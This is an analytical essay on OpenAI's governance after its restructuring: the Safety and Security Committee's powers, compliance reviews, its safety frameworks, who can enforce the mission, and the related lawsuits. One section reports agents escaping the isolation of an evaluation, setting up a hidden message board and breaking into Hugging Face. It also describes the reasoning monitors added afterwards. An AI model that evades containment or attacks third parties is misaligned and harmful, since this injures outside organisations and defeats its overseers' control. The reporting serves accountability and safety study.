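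The California agreement does not require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, though *OpenAI Report Card* also claims that it does. If the committee needs engineers to check the company's tests, the Foundation's board can demand them under its right to receive staff and services from the company at no charge, but the agreement does not require the board to do so.

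## What does the first year under the new structure show?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its power to delay models. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has also kept most of its written promises to California and Delaware. But the year's most serious safety failure seems to have developed without the committee's knowledge. OpenAI has been slow to staff the Foundation, and it does not appear to have published the report on its mission that was due in late October 2026.

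### Models the committee delayed

The best evidence that the committee has real influence is still Zico Kolter's testimony about its two formal requests for a delay, which Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, the committee had on many other occasions asked for information or data before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed models too.

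The informal delays may be the better evidence. If a request for data can delay a model's release, the company must be treating the SSC's review as required. That suggests the SSC has a right of approval, not just a chance to object.

Even after the testimony, the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened, as Not For Private Gain points out. The SSC had its powers for more than a year before the restructuring, so one or both of the formal delays could have happened before then. They could have lasted a few days or several months. Kolter said that nobody resisted, but there would also have been little resistance if the committee never asked for anything expensive.

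OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns in September 2026, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether the SSC had any part in the decision.

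### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They got around both restrictions, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

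The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Most of this activity came from an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. The timeline below follows it, except for the entries for 27 June and 7 July, which come from Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
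|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
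| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed that someone had attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it then connected to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and the public |

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the warning signs about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. They blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the damaged service, which happened to erase the board. By 8 July the agents had set up another.

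Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the incident. OpenAI says it found out through its own alert of 19 July. California has since sued over the incident, and according to its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it became aware only after Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

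Far less is public about the SSC. Three days after the disclosure, a spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the May observations, the outage or the decision to resume testing, and its August summary doesn't mention the committee.

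The SSC probably didn't know about the message board. If the leaders running the response were unaware of it, a committee of part-time directors is unlikely to have known about it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It quarantined the model, moved staff to safety and security work, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It said this came at significant cost and delayed its research.

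Some of the changes address the missed warnings. OpenAI already had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires them whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also told members of Congress that it was building an automated shutdown system (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*).

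OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. It hasn't said whether those rules involve the SSC. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run "remains on hold" while it gathered more evidence about safety. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI may well have finished its checks by then, but nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC approved the restart or heard about it beforehand.

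OpenAI has let outsiders look more closely. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. In November, METR and three other groups began assessing the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Those assessors could supply some of the expertise the SSC lacks, if the committee sees their work.

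These reforms remain voluntary, as *OpenAI Report Card* points out critically, although OpenAI has also asked California's governor for stricter safety rules with independent audits. The SSC could make some of them compulsory for the company, because it can require measures that reduce risk, but there is no public sign that it has. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to continue OpenAI's pause on models until independent oversight existed. By law OpenAI already has an overseer that doesn't answer to shareholders, so the request shows how little the committee has done to make itself visible.

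### The compliance review

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on twenty commitments in the restructuring agreements. Five people at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the review. They were not neutral, since their campaign had fought the restructuring. Even after the states won concessions, its *November Update* called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", though much better than the original plan.

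| Rating | Commitments | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | California headquarters; Foundation's control through Class N stock; shared mission; publishing the OpenAI Charter; SSC's power to halt releases | Public documents and Kolter's testimony |
| Presumed compliant (8) | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; Foundation's approval rights; SSC's place in the Foundation; its chair's access to company meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; advance notice of major changes; directors' training | Mostly that no breach has come to light |
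| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | New protections, but also lawsuits and criticism from experts |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Considering only the mission on safety and security; giving the Foundation enough staff and resources; a majority of independent directors | The Hugging Face incident; no visible oversight staff; directors' business ties |
| Uncertain (1) | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees | OpenAI has not published the details |
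| To be determined (2) | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the annual mission report | The deadlines had not passed |

Even these reviewers rated none of the commitments as clearly broken, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But they could confirm full compliance with only five of the twenty, and they had little evidence either way on the eight they presumed OpenAI had kept. For example, nobody outside OpenAI and the states knows how often the attorneys general meet the company or what they discuss. Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September has since settled the question of the second director.

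The most serious rating is also the hardest to justify. Because OpenAI missed so many warnings, the reviewers suspect that it broke the safety-and-security clause. They quote an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This is good evidence that OpenAI handled safety badly, but much weaker evidence that it broke the clause, which restricts what directors may consider when they decide. The public record doesn't show that any director took part in the decision to resume testing, let alone that one did so to protect shareholders.

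OpenAI itself attributes the attack to causes other than profit: the models' training, the missing monitors and weak procedures for passing on concerns. Its decision to pause training afterwards also fits the clause, although an ordinary company that had just let its software attack a third party might have done the same to limit the damage to its business.

The reviewers have a stronger case on resources, because they found no sign that the Foundation has anyone working full-time on overseeing the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and the Foundation doesn't employ any. But his description of the structure is still wrong, because the Foundation's committee is responsible for checking whether the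 company's safety work is good enough.

The October *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher in tone but reaches many of the same conclusions. It concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI has two published policies on dangerous models. The older, the Preparedness Framework, was last updated in April 2025. OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy California's AI safety law (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

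Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and lists several differences:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest danger level in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No matching commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
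| Safety Advisory Group | Judges risks and safeguards | No matching role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The campaign fears that OpenAI will treat only the weaker document as binding, because it wrote that one to comply with the law. OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

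The new framework goes further than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, so "watered-down" isn't quite right. OpenAI says there that it will assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, according to an analysis by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

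The Midas Project's main complaint is that OpenAI hasn't sorted its new models into tiers. OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 in June and July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September, and the group argues that this violates SB 53. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. If OpenAI did commit in the framework to assigning every new model a tier, it seems to have broken that commitment, unless it assigned the tiers privately and the law doesn't require it to publish them.

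Neither document fully covers loss of control over models that OpenAI uses only internally. The framework that covers loss of control applies mostly to released models, and the one that covers internal models doesn't assess that risk. This gap would have mattered in July, when OpenAI lost control of an internal model in the Hugging Face attack. The Preparedness Framework had some relevance because it covers cyber operations, but neither policy directly addressed what happened.

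The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "critical" level, because the framework doesn't specify safeguards for such a model. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated Astra as critical in cyber operations without having made that update. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and evaluation, drew up new safeguards and said in August that it would revise the framework. The framework still described OpenAI as it was before the restructuring. It mentioned neither the two separate entities nor the SSC's power to require safeguards and halt releases, so staff could not have learned from it when to involve the committee.

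### Departures and dissolved teams

OpenAI closed four safety teams over roughly two years, according to the detailed account in *OpenAI Report Card*. The report also claims that all four were dissolved since the restructuring, which is an overstatement because two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were gone in 2024, before it took place. The other two are Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The source for the claim that OpenAI dissolved Preparedness just before the Hugging Face incident is a careers website.

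That claim, if true, is the most worrying of the four. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February as its new head of preparedness, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In May Kolter told the court that the preparedness team handled the Preparedness Framework. Closing the team within weeks would have left the framework without its usual staff as OpenAI prepared to release its most dangerous model so far.

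Kolter also testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that other teams had taken over some of the closed teams' research. Closing a team therefore doesn't necessarily reduce safety work. Turnover among senior people is more concerning. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, and the company later fired three researchers from its safety and alignment staff. The firings were one reason for the House Democrats' letter. None of this breaches the restructuring agreements, which don't set a minimum number of safety staff. But the turnover makes the SSC's job harder, because the committee depends on the company's experts to tell it what is going wrong.

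### The Foundation's staff and grants

The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on making society resilient to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, who leads its work on life sciences. As of early September the Foundation still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain credits it with good hires and grant programmes that fit the mission. Recent projects on the Foundation's website include public health data and weather forecasts for small farmers.

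In March the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is far more than the nonprofit used to spend. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP. But $1 billion is only about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake, which is worth close to $200 billion. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out about 5% a year, or $10 billion. Not For Private Gain calls the slow pace surprising because Altman expects OpenAI to have something he would call AGI, at least internally, by the end of 2026.

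The 5% comparison is slightly unfair. Little of the Foundation's wealth is cash, and an organisation with no full-time staff until March could hardly have chosen $10 billion of good grants by the following spring. The late hiring is fairer to criticise, since OpenAI had been planning a richly endowed charity since December 2024.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic seem to have contributed to it through their businesses. If the Foundation's money replaces the company's, the main beneficiaries are the company's other shareholders.

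### The missing mission report

OpenAI's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due by 28 October 2026, on the natural reading of the agreements. The company had not published one by early September and does not appear to have done so by early December.

OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" allows it to report after the end of the calendar year, or the attorneys general may have privately agreed to a later date. Without an explanation like these, this would be the clearest breach of the agreements so far. It would also have been easy to avoid, because the agreements let OpenAI decide almost everything that goes in the report.

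OpenAI has published a good deal about safety in the meantime. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman propose a starting point for industry-wide safety standards. But such proposals don't replace an account of what the company did for its mission over the past year. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack, what resources the committee has, and when it has delayed models.

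### Which failures belong to the structure?

Much of what went wrong in July, including faulty test environments and warnings that didn't reach the right people, could have happened at any AI company, whether or not a charity controls it. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during testing, according to Not For Private Gain, which regards OpenAI's incident as the most serious. Meta is an ordinary corporation, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that a trust helps to govern.

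In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, reaches the more sweeping conclusion that leading AI companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal form. OpenAI's first year partly supports this, but the SSC's delays and the costly pause in training don't fit it very well. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who criticised its safety practices at the trial, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" they were still better than those of xAI, Musk's company.

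The failures attributable to the structure concern the Foundation's oversight. In October 2025 the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The SSC was central to that promise. OpenAI gave it the power to halt a release but, as far as anyone can tell, no full-time staff and no assurance that it would be told about problems inside the company. The old structure might have done no better, since it relied on the same committee and the same kind of part-time board. But the restructuring removed the charity's direct authority over the rest of the business, so oversight now depends much more on the committee.

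Every delay Kolter described came when OpenAI was preparing to release a model. The model that did most of the damage in July was never going to be released, so a review just before release would not have caught it. The SSC's mandate also covers how the company develops its models, and the committee could ask for reports on every serious incident in training and testing. OpenAI has not said that the committee already receives such reports.

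## Who can enforce the mission?

Only the attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue the Foundation's directors on the public's behalf for neglecting the mission. They cannot sue the company's directors for this; only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares can. Members of the public cannot sue over the mission themselves.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. The table shows who has it and what the others can do instead.

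| Who | What they can claim | Against | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general, under charity law | The directors neglected the charitable purpose or misused the charity's assets | The Foundation and its directors | Orders to act or stop, repayment of losses and, in serious cases, removal of directors |
| Attorneys general, under the restructuring agreements | OpenAI broke a promise or misinformed the state | The Foundation | An order to keep the promise, or a new challenge to the restructuring |
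| The Foundation, as shareholder | The company ignored its approval rights or broke a contract with it | The company and its directors | Replacing the directors, or a court order |
| Other shareholders | The directors failed to balance the three interests | The company's directors | A court order, and rarely damages |
| Individual directors | Their colleagues breached their duties | Their own board | Access to records, and perhaps a lawsuit |
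| Donors | The charity broke the terms of a gift | The Foundation | Enforcement of those terms, or the money back |
| The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | The Foundation stopped operating as a charity or enriched insiders | The Foundation and the insiders | Loss of tax exemption, and taxes on the insiders |
| The public | Nothing over the mission | Nobody | A complaint to an official |

### How the states reach the company

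Both attorneys general supervise the Foundation under charity law. A 2025 petition published by the San Francisco Foundation cites California case law for the attorney general's power to investigate a charity's transactions and sue over them.

Not For Private Gain points out that attorneys general regulate nonprofits, not public benefit corporations. If the company does something that harms the mission, a state relying on charity law has to show that the Foundation's directors should have prevented it. For example, the campaign says the directors might fail to remove company directors who undermine the mission, or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

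The second case would be easier to win, because the committee's members act for the charity and may consider only the mission. A complaint about the company's prices or lobbying would be much harder to win. The state would have to argue that the Foundation's directors breached their duty by leaving the company's board in place, even though that board had only weighed the interests the law requires it to weigh.

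Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the company's certificate of incorporation if the company abuses its corporate powers. Revocation would destroy the business on which the mission depends, so it is hard to imagine the state using this power here.

States can also sue the company under laws that apply to any business, whether or not it has a mission. Such suits may make OpenAI safer. The California Attorney General's November 2026 suit names both the Foundation and the company, but its caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not charity law or the restructuring agreement. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued both under consumer law.

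### A contract with California

The California Attorney General's agreement is a contract between the state and the charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The company is not a party, although many of the promises are about what it will do. If the company failed to publish its annual report on the mission, California's contract claim would be against the Foundation, which can replace the company's directors if they refuse to comply.

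The agreement is a contract, which is weaker than a court order. Regulators often settle cases with a consent decree, which a judge approves, and anyone who breaks one can be in contempt of court. Under this agreement, California first has to sue in San Francisco Superior Court and prove a breach. The agreement sets no fines, and the state would struggle to show that a late report had cost it money, so the natural remedy is an order to perform. Courts give such orders only for promises that are definite enough to enforce. The promise to report at least annually meets that standard, but the promise of "robust" governance guidelines is probably too vague.

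The agreement has no expiry date, so it will outlast the officials who negotiated it unless OpenAI and a successor agree to end it.

The agreement also rests on what OpenAI told the state. Its terms appear under the heading "Representations" and include both promises about the future and statements of fact, such as that the company's certificate contains the safety-and-security clause. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had omitted no material facts. It also relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity, and it reserved all its rights.

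California could therefore still challenge the restructuring if OpenAI misled the state. In May 2026 a coalition of civic groups argued that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the agreement and commission an independent valuation of the charity's assets. Even if the coalition is right, a court would be reluctant to unwind the restructuring after investors committed $122 billion to the new company. It would more likely give the Foundation more shares or stronger powers.

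### Delaware's statement

Delaware's document is instead a Statement of No Objection, which, as its name suggests, is a declaration that the attorney general won't oppose a transaction. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it. The Delaware Governor's Office, in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), also described the outcome as an agreement.

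If the statement is a contract, Delaware can sue to make OpenAI honor a commitment it has broken. If it only sets conditions, a breach would let the attorney general raise the objection she had held back, but an objection is less useful now that the deal has closed. Either way, Delaware could still sue under charity law, and its courts have the final word on what that law requires of the Foundation's directors.

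OpenAI's California and Delaware commitments are nearly the same. Not For Private Gain found a Delaware counterpart for every California commitment it reviewed except those specific to California, such as keeping both headquarters there.

### Notice, meetings and experts

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially weakens the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware is entitled to the same notice, except for a headquarters move.

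Under the California agreement, the 21 days don't start until the state has all the material facts, and a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. If a complete notice arrived at 6 p.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, the Foundation could not consent until 23 March. California would need a court order to stop the change, preferably by that date.

California can hire experts to review the changes that require notice and bill the Foundation, so the charity pays rather than the company. The state would need other funding to hire engineers to check whether the SSC was right to approve a model.

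OpenAI also has to make members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee available for meetings twice a year, and senior people from the company available every quarter, or more often if needed. It has to give the state "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The agreement doesn't require anyone from the SSC to attend the meetings, and it sets no deadline for telling the state about a safety incident.

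### The 2% rule

The Foundation holds more than a fifth of the company's shares, so it could sue the company's directors for failing to balance the mission against other interests. But it has little reason to, because it can replace them. A lawsuit would be more useful if the company issued new voting stock without the Foundation's approval, or refused to provide staff it had promised by contract. Even then, the Foundation's board would have to authorise the suit, and nine of that board's eleven members are also directors of the company.

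Other shareholders have to meet section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, which currently bars any suit to enforce the balancing duty unless the plaintiffs own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) covered only derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the corporation's behalf. The current text also covers individual suits and "any other type of action", so a small stockholder can't avoid the threshold by suing in their own name.

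In June, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion, at which 2% of the company is worth $17.04 billion. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion. A former employee with $10 million in stock would have needed about 1,700 others with as much to reach the 2% threshold in June.

Microsoft easily meets the ownership threshold for suing. Nvidia and SoftBank probably do too, since $30 billion would buy about 3.5% of a company worth $852 billion. But these investors are more likely to sue because the board gave the mission too much weight than too little. The threshold does at least protect directors who favour the mission from suits by small investors who want higher profits.

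If the company were listed, $2 million in shares would be enough. The 2% threshold is lower only for listed companies worth less than $100 million. At OpenAI's June valuation, $2 million would buy about 0.0002% of the shares.

Stockholders suing over safety may be able to avoid the ownership threshold. Section 367 limits suits over the balancing duty, but the safety-and-security clause bars directors from balancing at all. A stockholder with a single share could argue that a suit over the clause is an ordinary derivative suit, for which Delaware sets no minimum holding, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains. OpenAI would presumably reply that the clause only adjusts the balancing duty, so the threshold still applies.

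The stockholder has the stronger argument on the statute's wording but would face other obstacles. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must have owned stock when the directors acted. They must also first ask the board to sue, or show that most of its members could not consider the request impartially. And they would need evidence that the directors had considered profit. A former safety researcher who kept some stock is more likely to sue than a large investor, who gains nothing from a rule requiring directors to ignore investors' returns.

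### Directors and donors

A director who thinks the rest of the board has betrayed the mission may not be able to sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors can't sue on a corporation's behalf merely because they are directors. The Foundation's directors might be able to sue as members instead, because they are its only members and Delaware law generally treats the members of a corporation without stock like stockholders. This could include Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who serve only on the Foundation's board.

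California is more generous about who can sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), its Supreme Court let a minority of a charitable college's trustees sue to stop the majority from abandoning osteopathy, which the college existed to teach. The court reasoned that an attorney general might not know about misconduct inside a charity, or might be too busy to act on it. That reasoning fits OpenAI well, but OpenAI is a Delaware charity, and a California court might apply Delaware's rule to it.

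Directors have a more reliable power to obtain information. Delaware law lets them inspect corporate records for purposes reasonably related to their role, and a director who found evidence of a breach could take it to an attorney general.

Donors usually can't control a gift once they have made it. They may be able to sue if they gave the money on stated conditions or kept a right to enforce them, but the claim covers only the gift. Someone who had given OpenAI $1 million for safety research could ask a court to make the charity use the money for that purpose or return it, but couldn't use that condition to change how the whole company is run. Donors must also sue within a time limit. A judge dismissed the case brought by Musk, OpenAI's best-known donor, after a jury found that he had sued too late, as O'Brien reported.

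### The Internal Revenue Service

The IRS can revoke the Foundation's tax exemption if it stops operating for charitable purposes, but that would not make anyone follow the mission. The Foundation would keep the same purpose clause and directors and have less money. If it sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it could owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax at the current 21% corporate rate. Much of the financial loss from the directors' misconduct would fall on the people the charity exists to help.

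A more precise penalty is the tax on insiders who take too much from a charity. The IRS can charge them 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't pay it back. It is less clear whether this tax would apply to a contract between the company and a supplier in which a director owns stock, because the charity would not have paid the supplier.

The IRS is also poorly placed to judge whether OpenAI is following its mission. It examines whether an organisation operates as a charity and whether insiders profit from it, not whether a committee should have delayed a model's release. Anyone can send it a complaint, but private citizens generally can't sue to make it tax someone else.

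### Why the public can't sue

The public can't sue because there are too many potential plaintiffs and they want different things. If anyone who stood to benefit from AGI could enforce the Foundation's purpose, about eight billion people would have a claim. One person might sue because OpenAI released a medical model too early, and another because it released it too late. The Foundation would have to pay for its defence each time, and a judgment against one plaintiff might not stop the next. The law avoids this by giving the claim to an official who represents everyone.

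Courts sometimes make an exception for a small, clearly defined group with a special interest in a charity, such as the residents of a home it plans to close. A mission to benefit all of humanity leaves almost no room for that exception, because nobody's interest in it is special. OpenAI's founders chose the broadest possible beneficiary, which makes enforcement of the mission unusually dependent on the state.

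The PBC statute also bars such claims against the company's directors. This is sensible, because directors who must balance several interests would be hard to protect from lawsuits if everyone who lost out from a decision could sue. But the rule leaves enforcement to stockholders, whose financial interest is one of those the directors must balance.

People can still sue OpenAI for harm they suffer. A parent who claimed that ChatGPT had injured a child, for example, would have to prove negligence or a defective product, and the mission would not strengthen that claim.

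Members of the public can't enforce the mission themselves and can only try to persuade an official to act. After a long campaign by outside groups, the two attorneys general prompted OpenAI to drop its plan to end nonprofit control. But California declined to join Musk's suit because, according to PYMNTS, its attorney general's office found that he had not shown how doing so would serve the public interest. The office was also concerned that he might be trying to use OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. The refusal was a reasonable use of the office's discretion, and it shows why the law doesn't let every critic sue on the public's behalf.

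### How strong is state supervision?

*Not For Private Gain* suggests that the states may supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than they did before the restructuring, even though charity law now covers less of the business. The states have specific promises to enforce, and regular meetings have made once-optional supervision routine.

This is persuasive for promises that are easy to check. California can show that a report never appeared without proving that any director was disloyal. The notice rules should also work well, because OpenAI could hardly hide a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

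Decisions about safety are different, because the state needs to know what happened inside the company. After the Hugging Face attack, California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026), which is quick for a government.

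But in its complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, alleging that the company answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the state's account is accurate, a year of supervision by contract had not given California a clear view of the company's safety problems, and the state had to rely on powers it would have had without the agreement.

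Limited resources also make enforcement harder, especially for Delaware. A spokesperson for its attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state does not often intervene in this way, and that the cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. The office relied on outside lawyers and bankers to review the restructuring. To challenge a decision by the SSC, it would need similar help, as well as people who understand AI.

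The states also have reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. According to California's agreement, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, and Delaware's governor said he was proud that OpenAI would keep calling Delaware home. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may have other priorities. California's lawsuit is good evidence that these interests don't always prevail, but neither state's terms require its attorney general to act on a breach.

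Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposed giving the power to enforce the mission to an independent party with the resources and incentives to use it, either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. The restructuring agreements did not create such a commission. With its own budget, one could have reviewed the SSC's decisions as they happened, without waiting for an incident serious enough to justify a subpoena.

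## What have the lawsuits tested?

No court has decided whether OpenAI's restructuring was consistent with its mission. Elon Musk came closest to a ruling, but he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Two suits from November 2026, one by California and one by four nonprofits, name both the Foundation and the company as defendants. Both suits rely on business law that would apply in much the same way if OpenAI had no mission.

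### The terms of Musk's gifts

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. On 5 August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Three of his original 26 claims were derivative claims on the charity's behalf, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed because Musk had no standing.

Musk could still sue over promises made to him. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. A donor creates such a trust by giving property for a specific charitable purpose to someone who accepts it on those terms, and the recipient breaches it by using the property for something else. Musk said he had made his gifts on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. His other claims included fraud and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

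Musk could not sue merely because OpenAI had neglected its mission, since that claim is for the attorneys general to bring. But he could cite the mission as evidence that his account of the terms was plausible. In a January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers described the two terms as "purposes consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By "charter" she probably meant the 2015 certificate of incorporation, which mentions open source, rather than the OpenAI Charter of 2018.

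Neither term was about safety, so even a complete victory for Musk would have established little about how cautious the mission requires OpenAI to be with a dangerous model.

### The 2025 ruling

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked the restructuring until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that he is likely to win.

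Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk an injunction in March 2025. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed at all "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also cited evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. Courthouse News reported that the emails he relied on did not meet the "high burden" for an injunction. But she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" it had solicited his donations on the basis of specific commitments.

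Other parts of the ruling favoured Musk. The judge agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm", according to Local News Matters, and she offered to hear the trust claim that autumn. The full case would otherwise not have been heard until 2027 or 2028. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence (NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025)).

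That reading seems fair, but the plan she was considering would have ended the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI dropped that plan two months later. Her remarks aren't a judgment on the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025.

Musk had also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the suit. Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case, partly under the Eleventh Amendment, which limits suits against states in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). Without Bonta, nobody on Musk's side had a clear right to represent the public.

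### A late attempt to undo the restructuring

Eleven days before the restructuring closed, OpenAI filed its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), asking the judge to rule for it without a trial on the four claims it still faced. She declined in January 2026, according to the order on FindLaw. She also held that Musk had standing even though he had donated through an intermediary. Microsoft still faced one claim, that it had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust.

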